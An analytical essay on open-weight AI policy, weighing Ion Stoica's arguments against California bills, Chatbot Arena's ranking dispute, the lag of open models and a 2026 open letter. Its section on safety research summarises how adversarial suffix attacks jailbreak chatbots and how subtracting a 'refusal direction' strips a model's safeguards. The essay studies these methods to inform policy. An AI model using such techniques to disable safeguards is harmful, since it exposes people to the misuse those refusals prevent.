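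SB 53 doesn't exempt open models, but it poses much less risk to them than SB 1047 would have. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so a company that publishes its weights must publish the same reports as one that keeps them private. The section on securing weights in a large developer's framework covers only unreleased weights. The staff analysis describes no general ban on risky releases, although a large developer must follow whatever its own framework says about them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation.

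The business groups still wanted the text to state that a developer's duties end once an unrelated party has substantially modified its model. This is the earlier problem of modified copies, but far less is at stake because the question under SB 53 is mainly whether the original developer must file a report, not whether it should have released the model at all.

SB 53 therefore plausibly fits the views in the papers Stoica signed, but there is no sign that he endorsed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of the bill's supporters and opponents does not include Stoica, Databricks or Anyscale. It does include Stoica's employer, the University of California, as a supporter, but the university's positions are not necessarily those of its professors.

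### SB 813

Another 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed letting AI developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the Attorney General had approved. In return, they would get immunity from claims for injury and property damage that their certified AI caused, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* explains. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

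In April, Fathom (2025) published a letter supporting SB 813 from 21 scholars and other experts. They included Bengio, Lessig, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all backed SB 1047, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote *Pitfalls*. According to Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, less far-reaching proposals like this one were also winning over opponents of SB 1047. Stoica did not sign the letter, and no statement by him on SB 813 has been found. The bill might have appealed to a company worried about being sued over an open release, but certifiers, like developers under SB 1047, would have had to judge a model that others could later change.

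## Do open models bring the safety and competition Stoica expects?

In the 2024 interview, Stoica claimed that openness allows shared safety testing and keeps a few companies from controlling AI in secret. Evidence from the two years since supports the first claim for certain kinds of research. The second claim has come partly true, mostly because of Chinese companies.

### What Stoica said in 2025

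In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. Stoica discussed it on a podcast on February 1. According to the episode description (TechCrunch, *DeepSeek*, 2025), he believed the future of AI lay in "doubling down on open source", and the podcast also revisited SB 1047. He spoke about the efficiency of open source in a lecture at Columbia University on March 28, as Currin (2025) reported in *Ion Stoica Highlights Open-source Efficiency Across the AI Stack*.

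By June, Stoica was concerned about China. In another podcast, Redpoint's *Co-Founder of Databricks & LMArena on Current Eval Limitations* (2025), the hosts said he sees the United States as "structurally disadvantaged" in open-source AI. Kevin Xu, who writes a newsletter on technology and China, gave a longer account that month in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. Xu reported Stoica as saying that the leading American labs all do more or less the same work in isolation, with no "shared artifacts" (reusable pieces such as weights or training software) to build on. Xu also attributed China's advantage to its industrial data and its promotion rules for professors, but did not always separate these points from Stoica's.

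In 2024, Stoica objected to secrecy because it gives a few companies control. He later added that it is wasteful. If five labs each spend $20 million solving the same problem in private, $80 million of the $100 million pays for duplication. That is a good reason for labs to share their work, but it has no bearing on whether sharing is safe.

### What Stoica's lab did with open weights

Vicuna shows how cheaply a university can build on someone else's model. In March 2023 LMSYS, a research group based mainly at Berkeley, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Training cost about $300. The team used GPT-4 as the judge and rated Vicuna at more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but called this evaluation unscientific.

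Stoica's lab did something similar for reasoning in January 2025 with Sky-T1, which cost less than $450 to train, according to Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025). The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 17,000 worked solutions, most of them written by another Alibaba model. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on a 30-problem American mathematics competition from 5 correct answers to 13. Sky-T1 beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on some mathematics and coding tests but not on advanced science questions, according to News Minimalist's *UC Berkeley researchers release affordable open-source reasoning AI model Sky-T1*.

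The $450 leaves out what Alibaba had already spent training Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the estimate used earlier for Llama, that training took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or about $3.5 million at $1 per 10^18. The lab paid roughly one eight-thousandth of the computing cost of the finished model. This supports Stoica's point about shared artifacts, and it also shows how much the Berkeley lab depended on a Chinese company's decision to publish its model.

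### Which safety studies need the weights?

Many safety tests do not require access to a model's weights. If the company allows it, a researcher can ask a closed model for help with a crime through its website and record the answer. But the company may change the model the next week, and then nobody can repeat the test. Researchers need the weights to keep a model fixed, look inside it or alter it.

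Zou, Wang and colleagues used Vicuna in an influential 2023 study, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They looked for strings of odd-looking text that would make a chatbot answer a harmful request. Because they had Vicuna's weights, they could calculate which changes to a string would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. They changed the string and recalculated many times. Strings they found this way also worked on some closed models, including ChatGPT. They had thus used a $300 university model to find a weakness in commercial products that outsiders could not inspect. The companies could then work on a defence, but attackers could also copy the method.

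In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave 13 open-weight chat models harmful and harmless requests and compared the models' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each step. The average difference between the two gave them a "direction" associated with refusing. Removing that direction from the activity made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Outsiders could not have done this through a website, because it required reading and changing the models' internal activity.

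These two studies are good evidence for Stoica's first claim, but some of his allies make a stronger one. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) repeats the software saying that with enough eyeballs "all bugs are shallow". In ordinary software, a volunteer who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty line and propose a correction, but a fault in a model may be spread over billions of numbers. Arditi and colleagues found an unusually simple way to change a model's behavior, but it turns a safeguard off.

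Weights also leave out much of what a scientist might want to know. James Landay makes this argument in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), which calls for fully open-source models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers usually cannot tell from the weights, for example, whether a model learned about a pathogen from a particular set of papers.

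### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena was the Berkeley group's attempt at open testing. In 2025 it became a company, LMArena (now Arena), with Stoica as a co-founder. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, including Stoica, 2025) presented voting by millions of users as possibly the best way to test AI. The votes measure preference rather than safety, and a voter may well prefer a confident wrong answer or a forbidden one.

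The ranking was criticized even as a test of preference. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

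Private testing can help a company through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points either way. The highest-scoring version will be rated about 20 points too high on average. Votes after release will gradually remove that error, but the company also learns which style of answer voters like, and it keeps that advantage.

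Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, so it was not unfair if some submitted more than others. This argument is weak, because a university lab cannot afford to produce 27 versions of a large model. The operators also said they published scores only for models that developers had released. But that April, Meta had already advertised a high score for a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation but published the weights of a different version. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and changed their rules. They also disputed some of the critics' figures, including the share of open models on the site.

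Arena, a public ranking run by advocates of openness, had favoured large companies, several of which keep their models closed. But outsiders discovered this partly because Arena had published much of its data. They could not have examined a company's internal tests in the same way.

### Has openness kept AI out of a few hands?

Whether open models bring the safety and competition Stoica expects depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. Mozilla gives two estimates for September 2026, one from the research group Epoch AI and one that Mozilla made from data on the length of tasks models can complete. In October, Epoch AI published a separate figure for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

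| Estimate | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | December 2026 | About 6 months |

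A lag of four months can still matter. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open one does so on tasks of about 7 hours. A company with a two-hour task can use either. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster on this measure.

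Open models also attract users because they are cheaper. In September the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60 percent of the price. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, made the point about cost in CEOInterviews' *Ali Ghodsi on AI model costs*, asking, "would you want to pay $30 million or $1 million?" Lambert and Xu report that American companies in coding, law and other fields use open models, including Chinese ones, and cite Airbnb's chief executive on the benefit of keeping data on the company's own machines.

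This is real competition, and it limits what the closed companies can charge. They still lead, since the four highest-ranked models in September were all closed. Open-model production is also concentrated. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight releases, in which the 2023 entries are all from Meta and the French company Mistral, and every entry from January to August 2026 is Chinese. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

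Stoica called open source "our best hope to stay ahead". If "our" meant America's, open source has not kept the country ahead so far. America's lead at the frontier rests on closed models, and it has fallen behind in open ones. Stoica could fairly answer that American labs did not take his advice, and his 2025 remarks amount to that complaint.

An American startup can keep a Chinese model it has downloaded, but it depends on Alibaba or a rival to publish the next one. For now, Chinese leaders favour publishing models openly. Scientific American reported that President Xi Jinping called in 2026 for "open source, collaboration and sharing". That policy could change, and the startup would have no say.

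### When dangerous abilities become downloadable

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a model's safeguards may not require retraining. Someone with the weights can find the refusal direction, permanently subtract it from the model and post the altered copy online. The original developer cannot withdraw that copy, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix gaps that users find in its safeguards.

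Suppose a closed model released in December 2026 is the first that can break into a typical hospital's network without human help. If open models lag by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimates for cybersecurity, an open model could do the same by June or July 2027, and from then on nobody could refuse an attacker access to it. The estimate comes from past models, so a particular ability might arrive sooner or later than that.

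The delay helps only if the closed developer notices the dangerous ability and warns those at risk, and they then fix their systems. A browser company can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may need more than seven months. Defenders get more time if the developer finds the danger during private testing and holds the model back.

Supporters of open models correctly reply that defenders gain access too, but defenders who can use closed models already had the ability half a year earlier. Open weights mainly help defenders who cannot pay for closed models, cannot send confidential code to another company, or find that a closed model refuses legitimate security work. Many small organisations fit at least one of these descriptions, so the benefit could be large, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the benefit to attackers.

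The reply is weaker in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A defender with the same model would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) cites subsequent reports that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of such models. On July 24 a group of 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

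The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that closed models can also be stolen or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that more people should be able to test the models society relies on. Stoica made a similar argument to Gizmodo in 2024. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

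Arena was among the first 25 signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Databricks and LMSYS appear on the longer list, which had grown to more than 270 names by August 3, but Anyscale does not. Only organisations signed, so the lack of Stoica's own signature is not evidence that he disagreed, and the signatures of two of his companies do not prove that he approved the wording.

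Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, leaving Anthropic the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement from Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought tests should settle the question.

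The same safety test could affect open and closed developers differently. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a closed developer can still release it with restrictions on its use, but an open developer may have to keep the weights private. This is fair if the danger is real, but a badly designed test would do more harm to open developers. Waiting for "demonstrated harms", however, could mean waiting for an attack with a downloaded model, when it is too late to withdraw the model. Tests before release can demonstrate a danger without anyone being hurt, and both of the policy papers Stoica co-wrote support them.

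Amodei also wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A White House official had said that Moonshot made Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Vicuna and Sky-T1 were also distilled, on a tiny scale. The signatories defended distillation as a normal research tool but accepted action against unlawful copying. Any rule would need to be narrow enough not to restrict a university lab training a model on 17,000 examples.

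By September, Mozilla reported, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Does Stoica's commercial interest matter?

Stoica's companies stand to gain from open models. Sequoia Capital, an investor, summarises his view that businesses care little about cost when they first try AI but a great deal once they use it at scale, at which point open models and specialised infrastructure have an advantage. Databricks and Anyscale sell such infrastructure, and Databricks released its own open-weight model, DBRX, in March 2024. But Databricks also sells customers access to closed models, so it doesn't benefit only from open ones.

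Arena, by contrast, can earn money whether open or closed models win. Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* describes every major lab as relying on the company, and gives its valuation as $1.7 billion and its annualised revenue as $30 million. But Arena has a strong interest in people trusting its rankings, which is a reason to give outside audits more weight than its own assurances.

The same suspicion applies to nearly everyone in the debate. Fortune (2026) questioned the motives of the companies that signed the July letter. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models. Closed labs benefit when regulators look harder at open ones, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks have warned of regulatory capture. Rejecting Stoica's argument because he has a financial interest would mean rejecting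 Amodei's too.

Stoica's financial interest matters less when other people can check his claims. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the work on refusal, and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag do not depend on his word. His interest is more of a problem where the evidence is thin, especially on whether defenders gain more than attackers. Databricks gets paid when a customer runs an open model on its platform, but if a stranger uses another copy of that model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital.
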